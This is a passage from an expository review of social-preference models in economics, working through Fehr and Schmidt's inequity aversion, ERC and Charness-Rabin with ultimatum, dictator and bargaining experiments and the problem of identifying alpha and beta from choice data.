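Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that the chooser will pick A. In A, she is $2 ahead of each of the others, so her penalty is 0.25·(2 + 2)/2 = 0.5. In C, she is $10 behind one person and level with the other, so her penalty is 0.5·10/2 = 2.5. In B, she is $10 behind one person and $10 ahead of the other, so her penalty is 0.5·10/2 + 0.25·10/2 = 3.75.

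ERC predicts that she will choose B, because her $10 is exactly a third of the $30 total, compared with 38% in A and 25% in C. Charness and Rabin's model predicts C, which has both the largest total, $40, and the highest minimum payoff, $10. These predictions hold for any α, k and w above zero, as long as β is no larger than α. Someone who cared only about her own money would be indifferent among all three divisions.

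Real experiments have rarely separated the models this clearly. *Inequalities between Others Do Matter* (2016) discusses a test by Charness and Rabin in which people chose between 575 points for each of three players and a division that gave 900 to the chooser and 300 and 600 to the others. The equal division was chosen by 54%. Charness and Rabin acknowledged that this did not establish their model, since other motives could explain the same choice. For example, Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts it for anyone with a β above about 0.72.

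The 2016 study therefore used four-player dictator games, with 453 participants in two experiments. It found that people's choices depended partly on the inequality between the other players, which neither ERC nor Fehr and Schmidt's model includes.

The study warns, as Engelmann had before it, that if an economist combined the models by adding a concern for the total to Fehr and Schmidt's function, the data could not identify all three motives, because the total already contains the comparison. For two people, the total equals twice the chooser's own money, plus any amount by which she is behind, minus any amount by which she is ahead. Suppose her α is 1, her β is 0.25, and she also gives the total a weight of 0.25. Her utility is then 1.5 times that of someone with an α of 0.5, a β of one third and no concern for the total, so the two would make the same choices in every two-person game.

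### Inequity as a loss

The gifts in dictator games suggest that each extra dollar of lead hurts more than the last. Being behind may work the other way round. Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti (2019), in *Prospect Theory, Fairness, and the Escalation of Conflict at Negotiation Impasse*, treat the other player's payoff as a reference point, and anything below it as a loss. They borrow this idea from prospect theory, in which each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. For a player who is behind, their function is

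U = own − α·(other − own)^γ, with γ between 0 and 1

If γ were 1, this would be Fehr and Schmidt's penalty. With γ below 1, closing a $10 gap reduces the penalty more than narrowing a $100 gap to $90. A player who is far behind may then choose a gamble that could nearly close the gap rather than a guaranteed but modest reduction.

Miettinen and colleagues tested this with 316 students in Jena, Germany. Pairs negotiated over 200 units of experimental money. If they failed to agree, the weaker player got 10 and the stronger got 200, unless the weaker player escalated the conflict at a cost to both. In one condition, escalation was expensive and left the weaker player with 8 units on average and the stronger with 86. Half the participants were guaranteed exactly those payoffs if the weaker player escalated. For the other half, escalation gave a 70% chance of 32 for the weaker player and 62 for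 the stronger, and a 30% chance of −48 and 142.

A selfish player who was indifferent to risk would never escalate, since escalating pays 8 on average and giving in pays 10. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that anyone with an α above about 0.02 would escalate in both versions, because escalating reduces the average gap from 190 to 78. Under this model, she would have no reason to prefer either version. If γ is 0.5, however, she cares about the square root of the gap, which is 13.8 if she gives in, 8.8 if she escalates in the certain version, and 8.0 on average if she escalates in the risky one. In the experiment, weaker players escalated 48% of the time in the certain version and 73% in the risky one.

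This supports the idea that people become risk-seeking when they are behind, but it does not rule out a taste for gambling with their own money, since each player's own payoff varied along with the gap. Some of the model's other predictions failed. It predicted more escalation in the expensive condition than in one where escalation was cheap but had only a 10% chance of success, but the observed difference was not statistically significant. In a third condition, where the weaker player had a cheap and credible threat, it predicted that every pair would reach an agreement, but 53% of negotiations failed. Miettinen and colleagues report that the model predicts the pattern of agreements much better when they add the logit model's noise.

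The exponent γ also changes the model's predictions for the ultimatum game. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the smallest share a responder will accept is the same for any sum. With α = 1 and γ = 0.5, it falls from about 23% of $10 to only 9% of $100. According to Fehr and Schmidt, responders still frequently reject low offers when the stakes are high, and the experiments they review include one with a sum worth three months' income. These rejections are hard to reconcile with a γ as low as 0.5, though with a γ closer to 1 the smallest acceptable share would fall less as the sum grows.

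### What is left when the comparison is removed

Fehr and Schmidt assume that own-payoff utility equals money rather than estimating it, so $2 is worth 2 to everyone, and they measure α and β in the same unit. Miettinen and colleagues do the same. ERC lets own-payoff utility flatten as a person gets more money, though the simple version above does not. In Charness and Rabin's model, a person's own money appears in both the first term and the total, and a third time if she is the worst-off, so no single term contains all of her interest in her own money.

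Even in Fehr and Schmidt's model, the split between a person's own payoff and the comparison with others depends partly on how we write the formula. Dean (2017), in *Social Preferences*, rearranges the utility of a responder who has less than the other player as (1 + α)·own − α·other. With α = 0.5, an extra dollar for her alone raises her utility by 1.5, because it also narrows the gap. If both players get an extra dollar, the gap stays the same and her utility rises by 1. Both forms describe the same choices, so we can't infer from choices whether her own dollar is "really" worth 1 or 1.5.

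By convention, we can define own-payoff utility as the value of money when everyone gets the same amount. The comparison then disappears in Fehr and Schmidt's model and in ERC, so an economist could measure own-payoff utility with the lottery method from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. He would offer a responder lotteries in which she and another person always win the same prize, and any curvature in her utility would come from her own payoff. The method would mismeasure an altruist's own-payoff utility, because part of the value she put on each prize would be her pleasure that the other person had won it too.

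## How wrong is a utility inferred from a person's own money alone?

A utility function that leaves out other people's payoffs may fit the data very well, but it goes wrong when an economist uses it to predict a different kind of choice. If we assume that people have Fehr and Schmidt's preferences, we can calculate how large the errors will be.

### A responder who seems to dislike accepting money

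Take a responder in an ultimatum game over a sum P who gets offers s of up to half. The gap is P − 2s if she accepts, so her index in the logit model, which is λ times the utility advantage of accepting, is

λ[s − α(P − 2s)] = λ[(1 + 2α)s − αP]

Suppose the economist has thousands of her choices, all with P = $10, and assumes that the index is a constant plus a multiple of her own money. His formula fits perfectly because the true index is also linear in s. But the slope he finds is λ(1 + 2α), so he overstates the effect of a dollar on her choices by a factor of 1 + 2α. The constant he finds is −λαP, which he will interpret as a dislike of accepting.

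With α = 0.5, the index is λ(2s − 5). It is negative for offers under $2.50, so he correctly predicts that she will usually refuse them. But if she is offered a private gift of $2, with nobody to compare herself with, his formula gives an index of −λ, while the true index is 2λ. If λ = 1, he predicts that she will take the gift 27% of the time, but she takes it 88% of the time.

He might assume that nobody dislikes free money and set the constant to zero. The slope is then too low instead of too high. If λ = 1 and she gets offers of $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5 equally often, the best-fitting slope is about 0.34, so he will think money has little effect on her choices. He will predict that she takes $2 about two times in three, whether it is a gift or an offer in the game. That is too low for the gift and far too high for the offer, which she accepts only 27% of the time.

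He has to vary the sum to separate the effects of the two payoffs. When the sum is fixed, every extra dollar for the responder is a dollar less for the proposer, so the payoffs are perfectly collinear, and neither more data nor a different statistical method can separate their effects. If λ = 1, an offer of $3 out of $10 has an index of 1 and the responder accepts it 73% of the time, while an offer of $3 out of $20 has an index of −4 and she accepts it 2% of the time. A responder with a fixed dislike of accepting would accept both offers equally often.

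With both sums in his data, he can estimate separate coefficients for the offer and the sum, here 2 and −0.5. The coefficient on the offer is λ(1 + 2α), and the coefficient on the sum is −λα. Adding twice the second to the first gives λ = 2 − 1 = 1, so α = 0.5. He still has to assume that the size of the sum matters only through the gap. A responder who follows a rule of refusing offers below a quarter of the sum would produce much the same data.

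A slope of 2 is correct for a dollar that comes out of the proposer's share, and the 1.5 in Dean's version of the formula is correct for a dollar that doesn't change the proposer's share. The economist's mistake is to estimate the value of a dollar in one situation and use it in another.

For someone who is ahead, the error is in the opposite direction: an own-money fit understates how much she values money. A dictator who takes another dollar from the other player gains 1 − 2β in utility. With β = 0.25, money seems to matter half as much to her as it does. With β above 0.5, the fit implies that she would rather not have the money.

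### Chip values mistaken for attitudes to risk

An economist who keeps Nash's formula and looks only at own money has to explain the 40–20 split of Nydegger and Owen's 60 chips, worth 1 cent each to A and 2 cents to B, by the shape of the players' utilities. Suppose that x cents are worth x^r to a player, where an r below 1 means that the player is averse to risk. If A takes c chips, the product of the players' gains is

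c^(r_A) · [2(60 − c)]^(r_B)

This is largest when r_A/c = r_B/(60 − c), so the players should divide the chips in the ratio of their exponents. A 40–20 split therefore implies that r_A = 2r_B. If A is risk-neutral, with an exponent of 1, B's exponent is 0.5. B would swap a 50% chance of a dollar for any sure sum above 25 cents, while A would want at least 50 cents.

But the students who split a dollar in the same experiment all took 50 cents each, which implies equal exponents. If B's chips had been worth 3 cents and the players had again equalised their money, they would have split the chips 45–15, and B's estimated exponent would have been a third of A's. The estimated difference in risk attitude comes from the ratio of the chip values. An experimenter could check this by swapping the values. B would still get 20 chips if B were more averse to risk, but would get 40 if the players were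 equalising money.

Knowing the value of the other player's chips also changes the estimate. In one of their 1982 games, Roth and Malouf had pairs divide 100 chips worth 1 cent each to one player and 3 cents each to the other. Players who knew only the value of their own chips split them equally, so their estimated exponents would be equal. When both players knew both values, the player with the 1-cent chips got about 35 more chips on average, excluding one pair in which the other player took all 100. That split implies one player's exponent was about twice the other's. It is hard to see why learning what someone else's chips are worth would change a person's attitude to gambles over her own money.

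Fehr and Schmidt's preferences can produce the 40–20 split without any difference in risk attitude. At 40–20, each player has 40 cents and there is no gap, so each has a utility of 40. Now move a small amount from A to B. For each cent that A gives up, B gains 2 cents and a gap of 3 cents opens between them. A's utility falls by 1 + 3α_A, and B's changes by 2 − 3β_B. Since both start from 40, the product rises only if B gains more than A loses:

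2 − 3β_B > 1 + 3α_A, which means α_A + β_B < 1/3

A move in the other direction never raises the product, because A would gain at most 1 for each cent and B would lose at least 2. The product has a single peak, so if no small change from equal money raises it, no large change does either. Equal money is therefore Nash's solution whenever α_A + β_B is at least a third. An α_A of 0.5 is enough, even if B does not mind being ahead.

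If the two players' aversions are weaker, the agreement falls between equal chips and equal money. With α_A and β_B both at 0.1, Nash's formula gives A about 36 chips, and the economist would conclude that A's exponent is about 1.5 times B's.

Scale invariance holds throughout this calculation, since multiplying B's utility by any positive number leaves the best split at 40–20. So bargaining may be scale invariant in the players' true utilities even though it isn't in money, but the experiment doesn't establish that it is. Even if the model is right, we can infer from ten identical agreements only that α_A + β_B was at least a third in each pair, not whether A disliked being behind or B disliked being ahead.

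### Lottery tickets when the other player's prize matters

Roth and Malouf's lottery tickets were meant to remove the problem of risk, and they do so for a player who doesn't care whether her opponent wins. Suppose she does care. Let her utility be 1 if she wins her prize, g if her opponent wins his, and 0 if neither does. If she has a share p of the tickets and he has the rest, her expected utility is

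p + g(1 − p) = (1 − g)p + g

This is a rescaled version of p, and the rescaling would be harmless if it applied to every outcome. It doesn't apply when the players fail to agree, because then neither can win and her utility is still 0. She therefore bargains like a selfish player who would get −g/(1 − g) of the tickets if the talks failed. In the earlier example g was −0.3, so she behaves as if she would get 23% of the tickets without an agreement. Nash's formula gives her that 23% plus half of the remaining 77%, for a total of 62%. An observer who knows that she would really get nothing without an agreement may attribute her success to skill.

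*What Price Compromise?* (Bone, Hey and Suckling, 2006) describes a case in which altruism makes players less willing to compromise. Two players must agree on one of three lotteries for a prize that only one of them can win. The first gives one player a 75% chance and the other 25%, and the second reverses these. The third, the compromise, gives each player 40% and leaves a 20% chance that nobody wins. For selfish players, the product of utilities is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 in either unequal lottery and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 in the compromise. Bone and colleagues prove that Nash's theory rules out the compromise here even if one player has more bargaining power than the other. Yet pairs in their experiment agreed on it rather often.

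If each player values the other's win at half of her own, the products become 0.547 and 0.36, so the compromise does even worse. If the players care only that somebody wins, they have no reason to pick the one lottery that may have no winner. Disliking the other's win has the opposite effect. In this example, the compromise has the largest product if each player dislikes the other's win more than an eleventh as much as she values her own. But envy may not explain the experiment's results, because the players knew little about each other's prizes. Bone and colleagues suggest that the players may have made a sacrifice to reach a compromise, one that is irrational under Nash's theory.

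### Players who could do well without an agreement

A player's disagreement payoff is the money she gets if bargaining fails. If both players care only about their own money and are neutral to risk, Nash's bargaining solution gives each of them her disagreement payoff plus half of what is left after both disagreement payoffs are subtracted from the total. So an extra dollar of her own disagreement payoff should raise her share by 50 cents, and an extra dollar of her opponent's should lower it by 50 cents.

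*How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2011) studies two bargaining games, one in which players made simultaneous demands and one in which they bargained freely. Both players knew the disagreement payoffs, the amounts each would get if they failed to agree. These were unequal and changed from round to round. The players' shares moved with the disagreement payoffs, but less than predicted, both when a player's own payoff changed and when her opponent's did. This held in both games and for two different sums of money.

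If players care only about their own money, risk aversion doesn't explain why their shares respond so weakly to changes in their disagreement payoffs. Suppose that two players divide $10, each gets $1.25 if they fail to agree, and the utility of money is its square root. Nash's solution gives each player $5, and a small increase in one player's disagreement payoff raises her share by about 67 cents per dollar. That is even further from the observed response than the 50 cents predicted for risk-neutral players. Anbarci and Feltovich show that standard expected-utility models can't account for the weak response even with risk aversion, while a model of other-regarding preferences can.

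Fehr and Schmidt's preferences are one way to produce a weak response. In the table, two players divide $10, and player 2 gets nothing if they disagree. In the last column, both players have an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25.

| Player 1's disagreement payoff | Player 1's share if both care only about own money | Player 1's share if both are inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $2 | $6.00 | $5.00 |
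| $4 | $7.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | $8.00 | $6.50 |
| $8 | $9.00 | $8.25 |

*Nash's solution, with each player's gain measured from her utility if the talks fail.*

Player 1's advantage doesn't increase her share until her disagreement payoff passes about $4.29. Her share then rises faster than a selfish player's would, though it stays lower in this example. An attachment to equal splits as a convention could also keep shares near half, so a weak response to disagreement payoffs is stronger evidence against own-money utility than for this particular alternative.

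The last two rows also show how easily inequity aversion can be mistaken for weak bargaining power. Suppose an economist saw only these two agreements and assumed that the players were selfish but had unequal bargaining power. In both agreements, player 1 gets her disagreement payoff plus exactly an eighth of what is left, so he would conclude that she was a weak bargainer. He would then predict that a player with a disagreement payoff of $2 gets $3, when she actually gets $5.

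### What bargaining outcomes can identify

Applied work on bargaining often assumes that utility is linear in money. Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer (2011), in *Learning From a Piece of Pie*, object that any test of Nash's theory then also tests this assumption, so a rejection doesn't show which of the two is wrong. They ask what an economist could learn without the assumption if the players' utilities are unobserved. For as many bargains as needed, the economist observes the sum to be divided, what each player would get without an agreement, and how the players divide the money.

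With no further restrictions, an observer learns nothing about whether Nash's bargaining theory is right, because any efficient division of the money fits it. Suppose he takes each player's utility to be her own money, and claims that her utility without an agreement was always one cent less than the amount she received. The product of the players' gains is then largest at the split he observed, whatever it was.

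Nash's theory becomes testable only under what Chiappori and colleagues call exclusion restrictions. One is that a player's utility without an agreement doesn't depend on the size of the sum the players failed to divide. Another is that something affects each player's utility but not the other's, such as her own disagreement payoff.

Suppose player 1 gets $5 with a disagreement payoff of $1 in two bargains. Player 2 gets $5 with a disagreement payoff of $1 in the first, and $7 with a disagreement payoff of $3 in the second. Under Nash's formula, player 2's two positions must then have the same effect on the bargain. So if player 1 gets $6 and player 2 gets $5 when their disagreement payoffs are $2 and $1, player 1 must also get $6 when their disagreement payoffs are $2 and $3 and they divide $13. An economist can check this without knowing the shape of either player's utility.

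Under somewhat stronger conditions, he can also recover each player's utility up to the usual arbitrary zero and unit. One sufficient condition is that each player has a disagreement payoff that affects her only if the talks fail. Chiappori and colleagues extend the result to noisy data by adding an assumption about the noise. The method recovers the curvature of a utility function without offering anyone a lottery. They leave open whether that curvature has anything to do with risk, and it would be a mistake to assume that it does in the chip game.

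Inequity-averse players violate the exclusion restrictions. If player 1 would get $6 without an agreement and player 2 nothing, player 1's disagreement utility is 6 − 0.25·6 = 4.5. If player 2 would get $2 instead, it is 6 − 0.25·4 = 5. Player 2's disagreement payoff therefore affects both players' utilities, and the size of the sum affects how far apart their payoffs are at any given share. So when the test fails, the economist can't tell whether the players departed from Nash's formula or cared about each other's money.

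We can infer even less about utilities from data in which the disagreement payoffs never change. In *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, Chambers and Echenique (2014) consider a finite set of such bargains, in which every player's disagreement payoff is the same. They compare Nash's theory with two others, in which players maximise either the sum of their utilities or the utility of whoever is worst off. If the utilities can be any increasing, concave functions of own money, all three theories fit the same data, namely any in which everyone gets more when there is more to divide and nobody gets nothing while someone else gets something.

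Suppose a pair splits $10 equally and then splits $20 into $12 and $8. Chambers and Echenique prove that all three theories can explain this. If the pair had split the $20 into $16 and $4, none of the theories could explain it, because one player would have received less from the larger sum. All three could also explain the choices of a pair who always split equally because they strongly dislike inequality, and nothing in the data would suggest that the pair weren't selfish.

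### When own money is enough

An economist can avoid the errors in the ultimatum game by studying choices that change only the chooser's own payoff. If β is below 1, as Fehr and Schmidt assume, a person always prefers more money for herself when everyone else's payoff stays the same, so the economist will rank her options correctly.

He may still get her attitude to risk wrong. Suppose another person has $10 whatever happens, and our chooser, with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25, can have $10 for sure or a gamble with a 50% chance of $5. If she cared only about her own money and were neutral to risk, she would take the gamble when its other prize was above $15. But each dollar below $10 lowers her utility by 1.5, because it also puts her behind, and each dollar above $10 adds only 0.75, so she takes the gamble only if the other prize is above $20. He would call her averse to risk if he looked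 only at her own money. He can avoid this by having the other person win the same prizes as she does.

For ordinary shopping he doesn't need such a precaution. Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, study people who care about each other but buy goods in competitive markets, where no buyer can affect prices. They ask when a person's purchases depend only on prices and her own income, as a selfish person's would. They prove that, under some technical conditions, this happens exactly when we can write her utility as

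V(m(own goods), everything else)

where V rises with m. The function m, which they call internal utility, ranks the bundles she might buy. The other things in V can make her happy or miserable, but they can't change that ranking. This condition is called separability.

Separability is weaker than the earlier additive split between own and others' payoffs, because it requires only a fixed ranking, not fixed differences in utility. Dufwenberg and colleagues point out that the models of Fehr and Schmidt, Bolton and Ockenfels, and Charness and Rabin all satisfy it. Under separability, an envious shopper and a generous one with the same income and the same m will buy the same goods.

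They themselves call separability a quite strong assumption. It fails for someone who wants a larger car because her neighbours have bought one, since their purchase changes how she ranks cars against other goods. The result also requires that people always want more for themselves. Someone who feels so bad about being ahead that she would rather consume less won't spend like a selfish person.

When the conditions do hold, market data reveal only m, so Dufwenberg and colleagues conclude that other-regarding preferences can't be identified from market behaviour. An economist can predict what people will buy, but can't tell how they would respond to an offer in an ultimatum game or whether they would like a different distribution of income. The market outcome may even be inefficient by people's full preferences. For instance, if rich people care enough about the poor, everyone might prefer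 some redistribution that nobody can bring about through their own purchases.

In *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?*, Heidhues and Riedel (2007) find two further limits. When outcomes are uncertain, people with social preferences typically don't behave as if they were selfish, like the chooser who wanted a $20 prize. And when people pay for public goods, their demand depends on how they feel about others. A resident who pays towards a park changes what her neighbours get, so her contribution doesn't show how much she wants the park for herself.

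## How well can concern for others be measured, and what is it confused with?

An economist who knows that someone has Fehr and Schmidt's preferences, and knows her α and β, can correct the errors that come from fitting her choices as if she cared only about her own money. Researchers have published hundreds of estimates of these two parameters. The averages are fairly stable, but a person's estimates from one game poorly predict what she does in another, and the estimates of both parameters also reflect motives other than a dislike of unequal payoffs.

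### Finding a person's α and β

The most direct method is to find the point where a person's choice switches. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2006), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, asked responders in an ultimatum game over 20 units of money to say in advance which of the 21 possible offers they would accept. A responder who rejects 5 but accepts 6 has an α between 0.5 and 0.75. Blanco and colleagues assume she is indifferent at 5.5, which gives an α of 0.61.

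An ordinary dictator game can't locate β in the same way, because in Fehr and Schmidt's model it shows only whether β is above or below 0.5. Blanco and colleagues therefore gave each dictator a list of choices between keeping 20, which left the other player with nothing, and giving both players x, with x running from 0 to 20. The unequal option has a utility of 20 − 20β and the equal one has a utility of x, so a dictator who is indifferent between them has a β of 1 − x/20. If she keeps the 20 over 10 each but prefers 11 each, her β is about 0.475.

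These lists are less precise at the extremes. A responder who accepts an offer of nothing may have an α of zero or may want the other player to do well. One who rejects 9 out of 20 has an α of at least 4.5, but the game can't show how much higher it is. Some people also switch back and forth, and the researchers dropped 11 of their 72 participants because they had no single switching point.

With more choices, researchers can fit the logit model instead. They write down a utility function with unknown α and β, calculate the probability of each observed choice, and search for the values that make all the choices together most likely. The model treats an occasional inconsistent choice as noise, so researchers don't have to drop the person who made it. But if the utility function describes people's preferences poorly, the estimates will be poor too.

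Researchers can also skip the game and ask people how they would feel about various payoffs for themselves and someone else. Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman did this with students in 1989, and found that the dislike of getting less than the other person grew with the gap, but less than proportionally. No money depends on the answers, so they may be a better measure of how people feel about an outcome than of what they would give up to avoid it.

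### A sample of the Dutch population

Most experiments use students, but *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2008) used an internet panel that represents the Dutch population. In March 2004, 1,263 panel members played one role each in an ultimatum or dictator game over €10. Proposers and dictators chose among eight amounts that did not include an equal split, so they had to give either more or less than half.

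| Amount for the other player | Responders who would accept | Proposers who offered it | Dictators who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 5% | 1% | 7% |
| €1.50 | 16% | 1% | 1% |
| €3.00 | 32% | 4% | 11% |
| €4.50 | 93% | 39% | 51% |
| €5.50 | 92% | 53% | 25% |
| €7.00 | 68% | 1% | 2% |
| €8.50 | 58% | 0% | 1% |
| €10.00 | 55% | 1% | 1% |

*Responders answered for all eight offers. The first column of percentages leaves out 13 responders whose answers followed no pattern.*

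Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that responders will accept every offer above some minimum, and 53% of responders did. Another 43% accepted middling offers but refused both very low and very high ones. Taken literally, the refusals of high offers imply a very strong dislike of being ahead, which the model measures with β. A responder who turns down €7 because the proposer would get only €3 must have a β above 1.75, but Fehr and Schmidt assume that everyone's β is below 1.

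However, only about 2% of proposers offered more than €5.50, so a responder could reject €10 on the screen with little risk of losing it. Blanco and colleagues make the same point about seven of their own participants, who also rejected offers well above half. In the modified dictator game, where each choice had a real chance of costing them money, only two of the seven had a β of 1 or more.

Among responders under 35, 87% would have accepted the whole €10, compared with 31% of those over 54. In the fitted model, people over 54 have a β about three times that of people under 35 with the same education, income and other characteristics. More educated people have a lower β, while α hardly varies between groups, except that it is higher among retired people. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that experiments on students understate inequity aversion in the wider population. But the age difference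 in β comes partly from those refusals that cost responders little, so it may partly reflect a difference in what people like to say about large gifts.

Their utility function adds the square of each gap to Fehr and Schmidt's formula. They found that the penalty for being ahead was close to linear, while each extra euro of being behind hurt less than the one before. For small gaps, the average penalty for being behind was similar to the one Fehr and Schmidt had assumed, but for large gaps it was smaller.

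### Averages and types

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles that fitted Fehr and Schmidt's model. The mean α was 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 0.302 and 0.642, and the mean β was 0.331. In an earlier version, with 85 estimates from 26 articles, the means were 0.426 and 0.290, so adding more estimates changed them little.

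The interval describes uncertainty about the mean, and individuals vary much more than that. Someone with the mean values would reject offers below about 24% of the sum and, since her β is below 0.5, would give nothing as a dictator. Many people do give in that role, so we can't predict how a group will behave by assuming everyone has the average β.

The mean of α is also sensitive to small changes in the minimum share that the most demanding people accept. The distribution that Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999, with values of 0, 0.5, 1 and 4, has a mean of 0.85, and nearly half of that comes from the 10% of people with an α of 4. These people insist on at least 44% of the sum. If they insisted on 40% instead, their α would be 2 and the mean would fall to 0.65. If they insisted on about 48%, their α would be 10 and the mean would rise to 1.45. It is hard to distinguish such people in ultimatum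 games, so the median α, or the share of people who would reject a given offer, is a more reliable summary.

Another way to describe the variety is to sort people into types estimated from their choices. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk did this in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2019), using choices that students in Zurich made in two sessions a few months apart. About half were moderately altruistic and roughly four in ten strongly altruistic. About one in ten cared about the other player's payoff only when their own was lower, and then wanted the other player to have less. No purely selfish type emerged. The types were stable between sessions, and estimating parameters for each person rather than each type improved predictions only slightly.

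Both altruistic types value the other player's money even when they are behind, so their α is negative in Fehr and Schmidt's notation. Yet responders in ultimatum games usually appear to have a positive α. The two results can be consistent if responders reject offers for reasons besides a dislike of being behind.

Reviewers of this literature now distinguish several motives. In their review *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) separate preferences over the distribution of payoffs from reciprocity, guilt aversion (a reluctance to let down other people's expectations) and concern for one's image. They also consider how much people's views of a distribution depend on merit and luck. The discussion-paper version describes purely self-interested people as a minority.

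### The same people in four games

If α and β are stable features of a person, measuring them in one game should make it possible to predict that person's choices in another. Fehr and Schmidt called this one of the most interesting tests of their theory. Blanco and colleagues ran this test with the 61 participants whose α and β they could measure. Everyone made every decision once, without learning what others had done, and the experimenters paid for one game picked at random.

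Besides the ultimatum and modified dictator games, participants played a public-good game and a sequential prisoner's dilemma. In the public-good game, two players have 10 units each, and every unit a player contributes pays 0.7 to each of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player cooperates or defects, and the other sees this choice before making the same decision. They get 14 each if both cooperate and 10 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 17 and the other 7.

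The model makes a definite prediction for the player who moves second, whatever she believes about other people. If her partner has cooperated, her utility is 14 if she cooperates and 17 − 10β if she defects, so she should defect if her β is below 0.3. The same threshold applies to the public-good game, where each unit contributed costs a player 0.3 and reduces her lead by 1, so anyone with a β below 0.3 should contribute nothing.

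| Choice | People who should make it | How many should | How many did | Among those who should | Among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | β below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate when moving first | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Defect after the partner cooperates | β below 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

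*The ultimatum row leaves out two people who offered more than half. In the first two rows, some of the others could also make the choice, depending on their beliefs. The third row assumes that players know how β is distributed among the participants.*

In the top three rows, the number of people who made the choice does not differ significantly from the model's prediction. An economist who had measured β in one group and ultimatum offers in another would have counted this as a success. But the people the model predicted would make the choice were hardly more likely to make it than the others, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In the last row, the model predicted far too few defections, but people with a low β did defect significantly more often.

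These tests could miss a real connection, because the researchers measured each parameter only once per person and any measurement error would weaken the correlations. People still seem to have had consistent habits that α and β did not capture. Those who cooperated after their partner had cooperated also offered more in the ultimatum game, contributed more to the public good and cooperated more often when they moved first. Of the 61 participants, 20 were consistent across all these games, either always generous and cooperative or never.

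Blanco and colleagues suggest that the model succeeds for groups because it can reproduce the effects of different motives in different games, but that a person strongly driven by one of these motives need not be strongly driven by another. This would also explain why Bruhin and colleagues found stable types, since they gave people the same kinds of choices again, whereas Blanco and colleagues gave them different games.

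### Were the parameters chosen to fit?

In their 1999 paper, Fehr and Schmidt took a distribution of α from responders in earlier ultimatum games and a distribution of β from proposers' offers, and used them to explain behaviour in other games. They did not estimate α and β for individuals. Binmore and Shaked objected in *Experimental Economics: Where Next?* (2010) that the ultimatum data were consistent with many distributions, and that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen the one that suited the results they wanted to explain. Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had used the same distribution for all the games, and that their main predictions did not depend on its exact values.

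Blanco and colleagues' measurements support each side on different points. Their distribution of α did not differ significantly from the one Fehr and Schmidt had assumed, but their distribution of β did. They also point out that ultimatum offers can only narrow β to one of three wide ranges, and only if proposers know how likely responders are to accept.

The charge is stronger against Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that people with a high α also tend to have a high β, which they made to explain results from other experiments. Blanco and colleagues measured both parameters for the same people and found a correlation of −0.03. For 23 of the 61 participants, β was larger than α, which Fehr and Schmidt had ruled out. Under the assumption that players knew the joint distribution of α and β, the model predicted that nobody would contribute to the public good, but 44 people did.

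Some of the model's predictions, such as the one for nine competing proposers, hold for any α and β and so escape this criticism.

### Intentions

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher varied the proposer's options to separate the responder's dislike of being behind from a wish to punish the proposer. In every version, the proposer could propose $8 for himself and $2 for the responder (the actual payoffs were in points). He had one other option, which differed between versions.

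| The proposer's other option (proposer–responder) | Responders who rejected 8–2 |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | 27% |
| 8–2 (no real choice) | 18% |
| 10–0 | 9% |

A responder with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences rejects 8–2 if her α, which measures how much she dislikes being behind, is above a third, whatever the proposer could have offered instead. An economist who saw only the version where the alternative was 5–5 would conclude that 44% of people have an α that high, and one who saw only the version where it was 10–0 would conclude that 9% do. When the proposer had no choice, and so could not have meant any harm, 18% still rejected the offer. A dislike of being behind could explain those rejections, but not the other 26 percentage points when the alternative was 5–5.

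As Blanco and colleagues note, Fehr and Schmidt already acknowledged in their 1999 paper that α and β may reflect concern about intentions as well as equality. That makes the model more flexible, but an α estimated in one setting will mispredict choices in a setting where intentions differ. For example, an α estimated from ultimatum games would probably overstate how much a person minds a colleague's higher salary if the colleague had no part in setting it.

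The same problem may explain why β predicted so little in the four games. Blanco and colleagues measured it in a dictator game, where the partner had done nothing, but ultimatum offers and public-good contributions also depend on how the player expects others to treat her. They suggest that a model would need two versions of β for each person, one for distribution and one for reciprocity. They think both matter when a player responds to a partner who has cooperated, which was the one decision β did predict.

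### Beliefs about the other player

A proposer's offer depends partly on what he expects responders to accept, so researchers have to allow for his beliefs. They often assume that proposers know the true acceptance rates. Bellemare and colleagues instead asked each proposer how many people out of 100 would accept each offer.

Using proposers' beliefs instead of the true acceptance rates made a large difference. In the data, a proposer who cared only about money and knew the true rates would expect about €5.13 from offering €4.50, and only €2.22 from offering €3. He would make the nearly equal offer for selfish reasons, so an economist who assumed he knew the rates would see little evidence of concern for the responder. But the proposers didn't know them. In the fitted model's reference group, they put the chance of acceptance at roughly 54% for €4.50 and 42% for €3. With those beliefs, a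 selfish proposer would expect €2.99 and €2.93, so he would have almost no financial reason to choose the higher offer. If proposers still clearly prefer it, something other than money is probably the reason.

The researchers then used the estimates from the ultimatum game to predict how much people would give in the dictator game. The model that assumed accurate beliefs predicted that 67% would give nothing. The model that used stated beliefs predicted 7%, which matched the actual share.

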